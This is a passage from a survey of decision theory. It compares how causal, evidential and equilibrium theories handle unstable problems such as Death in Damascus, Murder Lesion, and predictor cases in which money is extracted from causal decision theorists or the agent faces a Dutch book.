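| 0.67, when you are sure that you will shoot | Refrain | Go on deliberating, if it is free | Your credences are irrational |
| 0.25, in equilibrium | Either | Either | Your credences are rational |

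Armendt compares a theory that recommends shooting, then refraining, then shooting again to an adviser who keeps receiving relevant news. The theory may seem a poor guide, but each new recommendation is an update and doesn't make the earlier one a mistake. He agrees with Joyce that foreseen regret is no objection to an act, since in these problems both acts would bring it.

He recommends a shortcut for people making actual decisions, which he thinks all three theories can accept. Anyone who sees that a problem is like Death in Damascus knows, without calculating the equilibrium, that her options would tie there, so she can "just pick" one. In problems with many acts, she may first need to exclude those that would drop out on the way to equilibrium.

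The short cut doesn't fit Armendt's unadorned theory very well. If your credence in the lesion is 0.2 and you see where further thought would lead, you know that shooting and refraining would end up tied. But on your present credences shooting is better, with a value of 2, so if you pick refraining, you choose an act that Armendt's theory ranks lower at that moment. He could reply that recognising the problem should change your credences at once. But the acts tie only if your credence in the lesion becomes exactly 1/4, and the short cut was meant to save you from working that out. It fits Joyce's theory better, as a guess at what he would permit after a calculation that you don't have the resources to make.

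### Whether pushing is merely optional

Egan thinks it is wrong even to say that Johnny may push the button. He says that he and the people he has asked have clear intuitions that pushing the button or shooting is irrational and that refraining is rational. In *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood calls Egan's cases compelling counterexamples and outlines a new theory that accommodates them while staying as close as possible to causal decision theory.

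According to Armendt, Joyce suggests that the intuition may come from framing and loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In equilibrium, pushing gives Johnny ten chances in eleven of gaining 10 and one chance in eleven of losing 100, while not pushing gives him 0 for certain. These numbers are utilities, so they already include how much Johnny dreads dying, and extra caution about the −100 would count that dread twice. Someone who thinks of them as money, however, could reasonably prefer the certain 0.

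We can partly test this explanation by changing the scale. If we add 100 to all of Johnny's utilities, pushing is worth 110 if he isn't a psychopath and 0 if he is, and not pushing is worth 100. Nothing on the new scale looks like a loss, but someone who has decided to push can expect only 11 when he could have had a certain 100, and his choice still looks foolish. A general preference for certainty might explain part of the reaction, but a fear of negative numbers can't explain all of it.

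Armendt thinks the intuition comes from taking one step of deliberation and stopping. You see that shooting looks good, infer that you probably have the lesion, and conclude that you should refrain. With one more step, you would infer that someone who refrains probably lacks the lesion, and shooting would look good again. Egan gives no reason for stopping after the first step. This is a fair criticism of Egan's argument, but someone can take both steps and still see a difference between the acts. If Johnny pushes, he should expect to do worse by 89 than if he had refrained, whereas if he refrains, he should expect to do worse by only 10 than if he had pushed. Under Gallow's graded rule, this difference is a reason to refrain, so a person who shares Egan's intuition need not have stopped early or treated utilities as money.

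Joyce partly agrees with Egan. He holds that a rational agent in the first version of Murder Lesion ends up leaning towards refraining, though not strongly enough to make it reasonable to refrain outright. The agent's equilibrium credence in shooting is 0.4 if we hold fixed how likely the agent is to shoot with the lesion (0.7) and without it (0.1), since 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. If we instead hold fixed how likely the lesion is given each act, the equilibrium credence is 0.6, and the agent ends up leaning towards shooting. Joyce prefers the first method but says he has no principled argument against the second, so the lean towards refraining is only weak support for Egan's intuition in this version of the case. Joyce also holds that the agent can rationally do either act, whichever way the agent leans, which Egan denies.

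### Two buttons

Ahmed (2012), in *Push the Button*, attacks the intuition itself, arguing that it leads to preferences that run in a circle. The earlier comparison of two buttons shows how the circle can arise. Only a psychopath would push button A, while pushing button B is no evidence of psychopathy but carries a fee of 1 (so it is worth −91 or 9 instead of −90 or 10). Three people who all take both boxes in Newcomb's problem would choose as follows:

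| Options | Someone who maximises on her initial credences | Someone who shares Egan's intuition | Someone in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or nothing | B | B | B |
| A or B | A | A | A |
| A or nothing | A | Nothing | Either |

Someone with Egan's intuition prefers A to B, B to doing nothing, and doing nothing to A. These preferences violate transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. Ahmed considers this untenable and concludes that the button case does not refute causal decision theory.

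The person in equilibrium does little better by this standard. She prefers A to B and B to nothing, but is indifferent between A and nothing. In a later book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed uses the comparison against equilibrium theories too, to argue that causal theorists must favour pushing A.

In *CDT for reflective agents*, Schwarz replied that A's value depends on the alternatives, because they affect what you expect yourself to do. The two preferences concern the same movement of your finger, but you hold different beliefs in each case, and transitivity applies only if your beliefs stay fixed.

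Schwarz also doubts that refusing to pay the fee in the choice between A and B would be a sign of psychopathy, unless psychopaths tend to be causal decision theorists. All psychopaths will die whichever button you push, so your choice only determines whether you pay. In the usual case, pushing A is evidence about you because it shows that you are willing to kill psychopaths. The evidence therefore also has a different source in each choice, which makes it less surprising that a person should value A differently.

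The reply works against Ahmed, but it helps Egan as much as Joyce. If the value of A can change from about −90 to 0 when the alternatives change, someone with Egan's intuition can also say that her reason for avoiding A applies only when doing nothing is possible. So the two-button argument doesn't show whether Johnny should refrain or may do as he likes.

Schwarz's and Gallow's recommendations differ more clearly when all three options are available. Schwarz recommends being undecided between A and nothing, with no inclination towards B. Suppose that someone who settles on B would remain 99% confident that she isn't a psychopath. She could then expect 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 91 = 8 from B, only 1 less than she expected from A. Under Gallow's rule, she has a reason of strength 80 to prefer nothing to A, one of strength 17 to prefer B to nothing, and one of strength 2 to prefer A to B. His procedure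 discards the weakest because it completes a cycle, so she should push B. A causal theorist will object that the fee buys her nothing except better news about herself. Someone with Egan's intuition may think the small fee is worth paying to avoid A.

### What fixes the credences

Ahmed's other objection was that Johnny can't be 90% confident that he won't press the button while he is indifferent between the two acts. Schwarz answered by pointing to other ways an indifferent agent can be confident. Joyce answers instead that the equilibrium figures are not simply Johnny's confidence in what he will do.

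Joyce takes the idea from Aumann's reading of mixed strategies in game theory. If Row plays Up with probability 1/2 in an equilibrium, Aumann takes the 1/2 to be Column's degree of belief that Row will play Up. Row doesn't have to toss a coin and can play one of her best acts. Joyce wants a similar reading for Murder Lesion, but notes that it has no second player to hold the belief. He therefore gives the agent's act credences a different meaning when deliberation ends. Until then, they are predictions. Learning that an act is better than the status quo strengthens her motive for doing it, and she expects to act on the motives she ends up with. In equilibrium, the credences measure the relative strengths of those motives and are "no longer straight predictions". An agent with a credence of 0.4 for shooting believes that people with her motives shoot 40% of the time, but she doesn't have to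 believe that she is 40% likely to shoot.

This would answer Ahmed, but it removes the support for the tie. Pushing is worth 0 to Johnny only if his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, and he gets that credence by multiplying 0.9 by his credence that he will push, which is a prediction about himself. If he accepts that 10/99 of people with his motives push, but thinks he is as likely to push as not, he should be 45% confident that he is a psychopath. Pushing is then worth −39.5. He can avoid this by adopting 10/99 as his credence that he will push, but then he faces Ahmed's question again.

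If the figure is a forecast, something has to make it accurate. The tie can't, because equal values give Johnny no more reason to push one time in ten than one time in two. A process in his brain might select his act, as Schwarz supposes, but it would have to select pushing with a chance of 10/99 in this problem and shooting with a chance of 9/28 in Joyce's second version of Murder Lesion. Those chances depend on the payoffs and the strength of the evidence, and a process that doesn't respond to Johnny's reasons has no obvious way of matching them. Joyce says that an agent whose motives alone determine her act will behave as if she were randomising with the equilibrium probabilities. This links her motives to her behaviour but doesn't explain why equally good acts should leave her with motives of exactly the right unequal strengths.

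Plommer accepts Joyce's account of the credences but points out that choosing an act outright is still unratifiable, so the worry about how an agent ever settles on one remains. A delay between picking an act and completing it adds to the problem. If you pick shooting and pull the trigger in the same instant, you have no chance to learn anything from your pick. But the man in Damascus has a night's ride to Aleppo. An hour into it, he has excellent evidence that he is going there, and Full Information requires him to use it. If Death's book is right 90% of the time, Damascus is now worth 0.9 to him and Aleppo 0.1, and he can still turn back. Armendt's theory also recommends turning back. Picking can settle the matter for him only if he can no longer revise his pick or ignores it.

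Johnny's situation is similar if he knows that he always breaks ties by choosing the safer option. Joyce permits that choice on each occasion, but knowing his habit makes Johnny certain that he won't push the button, and so certain that he isn't a psychopath. Pushing is then worth 10, so the acts no longer tie and he is no longer entitled to pick the safer one.

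## Paid coins and losing bets

An agent who picks between tied acts is vulnerable to someone who can foresee which one she will pick. Several philosophers have constructed cases in which a predictor exploits this and leaves a causal theorist with less than she could have had. Causal theorists also end up with less in Newcomb's problem, but they reply that the person who takes one box had better options. He was choosing between $10 and $11, while Mary, who takes both boxes, was choosing between nothing and $1. This reply works only in cases where the person who ends up with less had worse options.

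### A coin that Death can't foresee

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Ahmed gives the man in Damascus a third option. For a small fee he can let a coin choose his city, and Death can't predict the toss. If death is again worth −10 to him and survival 0, at least one city is always worth −5 or more, whatever he believes about Death. The coin is worth −5 − *f*, where *f* is the fee, so it is never the best option. Even when he is evenly undecided and each city is worth exactly −5, the coin is worse by *f*. It also isn't ratifiable, because if he supposes that he pays for it and thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, he would do better by *f* to go straight to one of them.

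Yet half of the people who pay for the coin survive, while everyone who chooses a city without it dies if Death foresees all such choices. An evidential theorist therefore values each city at −10 and would pay any fee up to 5 for the coin.

Schwarz replies, in a post also called *Dicing with death*, that the case is incomplete until we know what else Death can foresee. A man who remains undecided also ends up in one of the cities, through a process that looks random to him:

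| What Death can foresee, besides firm decisions | Staying undecided | Paying for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −5 | −5 − *f* |
| How the coin lands | −5 | −10 − *f* |
| How indecision ends | −10 | −5 − *f* |
| Both | −10 | −10 − *f* |

In the first two versions, a causal theorist who stays undecided does better than an evidential theorist, who pays a needless fee in the first and rides to certain death in the second. Only the third version, the one Ahmed has in mind, favours the coin. Schwarz argues that nothing is stable in that version, because foreseen indecision is worse than any of the options. He tests the intuition in favour of the coin by supposing that the man must give up his arms to use it. If the man is confident that he will do so, he should think that going straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival and lets him keep his arms. Schwarz suspects that people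 favour the coin because they assume some option must be rational and can see that neither city is. But he adds that deciding on the coin ranks highest if we rank the unstable states by what the man can expect in each.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider the same kind of Death and compare theories by the average utility their followers achieve. Their own theory tells an agent to ask which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, and to treat an accurate prediction as depending on that procedure. If the man's procedure selects a city, Death will be there. He has an even chance of escaping if it selects the coin, so he should pay for the coin. They agree that a problem is unfair if it rewards people for the decision procedure they use, but they see nothing unfair in rewarding people according to predictions of their acts. In *On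 Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives the causal theorist's usual answer, that irrational people can end up richer.

That answer is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. Every traveller faces one safe city and one city with Death in it. A man who dies in Aleppo could have lived by staying in Damascus, so his options were no worse than those of a man who paid for the coin. Death could foresee any choice he made for himself, but he could have prevented that for a small fee. In Ahmed's version, refusing a cheap coin therefore looks like a mistake and not just bad luck. Armendt's theory requires refusing it, and so does Joyce's permission to pick, because the coin is never among the best acts. Gallow's graded rule avoids this mistake. If Death is infallible, the rule gives the man a reason of strength 5 − 2*f* to prefer the coin to either city, so he should pay any fee below 2.5.

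### Boxes that lose money on average

The man in Damascus turns down something worth buying. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a buyer who pays for something he should expect to lose money on. A seller offers him two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them think that her prediction is 75% likely to be right, whatever he does. After subtracting the price, he gets these amounts in dollars:

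| | She expected box 1 | She expected box 2 | She expected neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy box 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences in the three predictions, in the order of the columns. Box 1 contains money if she predicted he would buy box 2 or neither, so his credence that it does is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. By his credences, buying that box has an expected gain of at least ½ × 3 − 1 = $0.50, so under the causal rule he should buy. But whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing money, so he loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25 on average. An evidential theorist avoids this loss by buying neither box.

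Further deliberation doesn't help him. The proof holds for any credences, including his equilibrium credences, so buying neither box always looks worse to him than buying one of them. He ends up undecided between the boxes, valuing each at $0.50 or more, and loses money if he picks one. None of his three options is ratifiable. If he supposes that he buys one box, the other looks better. If he supposes that he buys neither, buying either one looks better, because both probably hold $3.

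The seller doesn't need to be right 75% of the time. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can make a profit by putting between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in each box instead of $3. With 51% accuracy, she could use $2.02. The buyer would still expect to gain at least a cent from buying one of the boxes, but would lose about a cent on average.

A causal theorist could try to avoid the loss by tossing a coin to choose a box, which is profitable if the seller can't predict the toss. But Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the causal rule never ranks tossing a coin strictly above buying the better box, so a buyer could follow the rule and always settle ties alphabetically instead. A ratificationist has more reason to toss the coin, because once it is available, an even chance of each box is his only ratifiable option. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond by letting the seller leave both boxes empty if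 she expects the buyer to randomise. No option is then ratifiable, since a buyer who supposes that he will toss the coin would rather keep his dollar. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty the boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin would then cause the buyer to lose his dollar, so under the causal rule he would go back to choosing a box without it.

They don't accept that anyone predictable must have failed to follow causal decision theory. The buyer might be a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read, and they think a theory of rational choice should apply to such a program.

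Gallow's graded rule recommends paying for Ahmed's coin, and it also recommends buying a box. If the buyer supposes that he takes box 1, taking it is worse than declining by $0.25. If he supposes that he declines, and the seller's errors are evenly split between the boxes, taking box 1 would have been better by $1.625. The difference gives him a reason of strength 1.375 to buy it. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a different repair, which lets him have several sets of credences at once, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. If he judges each option by the set that is worst for it, he declines both boxes. Mary would still take both of her boxes, because doing so is better by 1 on every set. The drawback is that the buyer refuses both bets even though at least one of them must win.

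The seller's customers have good options, since at least one box always contains $3 and they can always walk away for free. But a buyer knows before he pays that whichever box he picks will probably be empty. Joyce could reply, as he could about Murder Lesion, that what an agent learns from her pick comes too late to guide it. That is true of which box is empty, but not of the fact that the chosen box probably will be. Any theory that lets him buy anyway leaves out something he already knows about the purchase, so the loss counts against that theory.

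In *More troublesome sequential choices*, a reply to the paper, Schwarz says he can't see any appeal in the idea that buying is right. On his view, the buyer should remain undecided, and profits on average if the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end. If she can foresee it, nothing is stable, and Schwarz thinks not buying is intuitively better. But he needs a fallback rule to support that intuition, and Gallow's rule gives the opposite answer.

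### Paying to avoid one's own choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their case so that the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't commit himself in advance, and he knows that on Tuesday he will follow the causal rule and buy a box. On Monday he treats that purchase as an event he can't control and expects it to cost him $0.25, so he pays the $0.20 to prevent it, even though refusing both offers would have cost him nothing.

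A *Dutch book* is a series of transactions that someone accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Many philosophers think that being open to a Dutch book is a sign of irrationality, though they disagree about books spread over time. A causal theorist can point out that her advice about Newcomb's problem also changes over time. Before the predictor examines her, she would pay to bind herself to taking one box, because that would affect what he puts in it. Afterwards she would take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that her advice changes because the examination ends her influence over the box, and that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

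If the buyer makes a mistake, it is buying a box on Tuesday, not paying the $0.20 on Monday. Anyone who expected him to buy a box on Tuesday would advise him to pay the fee, and an evidential theorist who expected to become a causal theorist overnight would pay it too. Schwarz makes a similar point, comparing the fee to a precaution against one's own foreseeable stupidity. The sequential case therefore adds little to the single offer. If the theory permits buying on Tuesday, the single offer already counts against it, and if it doesn't, the buyer has no reason to pay the fee.

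One could require the buyer to follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. He would then refuse the fee, since buying nothing is a better plan than paying. But this requirement doesn't help a buyer who faces only one offer, and it makes other verdicts depend on trivial details. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that Mary decides whether to eat a peppermint on Thursday, that the predictor examines her on Friday, and that she faces the boxes on Saturday. Under this requirement, she should take one box, because that is the best plan as of Thursday. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would come after the examination, and she should take both boxes.

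Ahmed has a Dutch book of his own, Psycho Insurance, which depends on how an agent chooses among equilibria. Pressing a button costs her $1 if a predictor expected her to press it and gains her $1 if he didn't. She can then bet that his prediction was right, winning $0.50 or losing $1.50. She trusts the predictor, so she will take the bet, and her totals are as follows:

| | He expected her to press | He expected her not to press |
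|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Don't press, then bet | −1.50 | 0.50 |

If she is sure that she will press, pressing is better by $1, and if she is sure that she won't, not pressing is better by $1. An agent who settles on pressing loses $0.50 for certain, although she could have left both the button and the bet alone. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, thinks she should be in the best equilibrium, where she doesn't press and expects to gain $0.50. He takes the case as a reason to prefer this requirement to a more permissive theory that accepts any equilibrium. (Gallow's graded rule is no help, because the two leads are equal.)

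Schwarz also doubts that pressing is stable. An agent who is sure she will press believes the predictor expected it. She may therefore conclude that if she didn't press, she would know he had made a mistake, and so would refuse the bet. She would then neither gain nor lose money, which is better than losing $0.50. If this is the right way to reason about not pressing, the sure loss disappears even under the permissive theory.

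### Paying to switch

Those losses depended on unstable choices or on a poor choice among equilibria. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, presents a case where the losing act is better by the same amount whatever the agent believes. There are three boxes, A, B and C. The agent takes one, and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle, from A to B, from B to C, or from C to A. A predictor left nothing in the box he expected her to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a bill for $100 in the one before it. Suppose that he is infallible and that she has taken A:

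| | He expected her to keep A | He expected her to switch to B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 0 | −100 |
| Pay $60 and switch to B | 40 | −60 |

Switching is better by $40 in both columns. By symmetry, she should also switch if she took B or C. She therefore always loses $60, while people who keep their first box break even. She would also have done better to take B at the start and keep it, since that gets her the same box without the fee. Gallow's own theory requires switching too, because it always favours a dominant act when there are only two options.

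Gallow defends the causal theorist by calling the result a tragedy of the commons within one person. When herders share a pasture, each may have good reason to add another animal, even though the added animals together ruin the land. An agent who can't bind her later self may likewise do badly through a series of rational choices. Schwarz objects that such tragedies require a conflict of interest. Herders who cared only about the total yield wouldn't ruin the pasture, and this agent wants as much money as possible at both stages.

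He finds a closer parallel in Newcomb's problem. If we could look inside the boxes over many rounds, we would see that a switcher's first box holds a bill for $100 before she touches it, while a keeper's first box is empty. The switcher then chooses between −$100 and −$60, and the keeper between $0 and $40. The loss at the second stage therefore comes from an unfavourable situation, and anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should accept it.

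The first stage is different because everyone has the same choice between a box with $100, an empty box and a bill. Schwarz finds nothing stable at that stage, and thinks the agent's three options are neither permitted nor forbidden. Like the box-buyer, the agent cannot find the $100, but she has no free way out.

The case also separates two ways of judging a plan. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* calls a plan *choosable* if it would be rational to choose it when one could settle all its acts at once, and *implementable* if each act is rational when its turn comes. An agent who could settle everything at once would never plan to switch, and would be undecided between the three plans that keep the first box. Yet only the plans that switch are implementable. This looks like a serious inconsistency, but it may not be unique to causal decision theory. According to *Evidence, causality,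 and sequential choice* (2024), every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has a similar problem under the assumptions about belief that such objections need.

### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's best-known sequential case targets the simplest argument for taking both boxes, that a person who takes one box knows she could have done better. In Newcomb insurance, the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and the transparent box is empty. Before she looks inside, she has to bet on the prediction. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. These are the totals in dollars:

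| | He expected one box | He expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet right | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet right | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet wrong | 175 | −25 |

If the predictor is more than 75% reliable, she should bet that he was right, whichever boxes she took. But in either column, "one box, bet right" is $50 worse than "both boxes, bet wrong", and "both boxes, bet right" is $50 worse than "one box, bet wrong". So whichever boxes she takes, she follows a sequence she knows to be worse than another. Ahmed concludes that causal theorists can't rely on "you could have done better" as an argument for taking both boxes.

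Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that an agent should make the most of what she controls now, and that she has no more present control over her later acts than over another person's. When she takes one box, she knows that she will bet that the prediction was right. Taking both boxes and betting that it was wrong would be better, but she can't bring that about, because if she took both she would still bet that it was right.

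The table supports him. The causal theorist knows how she will bet, so both first-stage choices are ratifiable for her. With an infallible predictor, taking one box is worth $125 and taking both is worth $25. Schwarz favours the better equilibrium, so his causal theorist takes one box and wins as much as an evidential theorist. Another plan would have paid her $175, but people who adopt it normally lose $25. No one is exploiting her, and she isn't irrational just because another sequence would have done better.

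More control could even make her worse off. Schwarz adds a coin toss that the predictor can't foresee, which she may use to choose between one box and both. If she could settle both stages at once, the only plan she could rationally choose would be to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong. That pays $125 if the opaque box is full and $25 if it is empty. If these are equally likely, she expects $75, less than the $125 she gets by choosing one stage at a time. The predictor fills the opaque box for someone who will settle on taking it alone, and she can't rationally settle on that if she chooses the whole plan at once.

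### Whether anyone could face the insurance case

Neal argues that Ahmed overlooks an instability. If the agent tries to choose a whole plan and rules out the two dominated ones, she is left with taking one box or both, and betting in either case that the prediction was wrong. The one-box plan is worth 75 and the two-box plan is worth 200*p* − 25, where *p* is her credence that the predictor expected one box, so they tie when *p* is ½. Leaning towards either plan makes the other look better, because *p* rises as she leans towards one box and falls as she leans towards both.

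To see how this would end, Neal imagines a screen that shows "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. Her choice is whichever number is on the screen when a timer runs out, at a moment she can't predict. She keeps pressing the button as her opinion changes, so the screen shows each number about half the time. Her reasoning then works as a randomising device, even if the rules forbid her to use one.

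This creates a problem for the predictor. If her final choice is random and independent of his prediction, and *q* is the chance that she takes one box, then the chance that he is right is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

When *p* is ½, he is right half the time whatever *q* is, but the case requires him to be right more than 75% of the time. To be that accurate, he would have to foresee the exact timing of her last presses, which might depend on a thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. Neal concludes that this would require simulating her thoughts in detail, and that no ordinary method could produce the case. Newcomb's original problem avoids this difficulty because it is stable, so few people would keep changing their minds.

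The argument applies to people who choose whole plans. Someone who foresees that she will bet on an accurate prediction has two stable choices at the first stage, and a predictor could learn which one people like her usually make. Neal notes that her choice would then depend on her initial beliefs, and he doubts that it should. His doubt about the stability of her deliberation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that she is unpredictable.

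If the predictor does simulate her, she may be the simulation herself, as Mary might have been. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of this and expects her counterpart to take one box and bet that the prediction is right, then on Neal's figures doing the same is worth $125 and every other plan is worth at most $100. That plan is stable, but she could instead go back and forth between the two plans that bet on a mistaken prediction. Neal thinks that sensible ways of resolving this instability lead causal and evidential theorists to the same good decision.

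His doubts about prediction apply less strongly to the case of buying boxes. Ahmed's predictor has to be right more than three times in four, but Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller can make money if she does only slightly better than chance against people who are trying to be unpredictable. They cite an online program that plays rock, paper, scissors by looking for patterns in people's earlier moves. Over about 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who meets a buyer only once has no earlier moves to study, but she can make money with much less accuracy than the program had.
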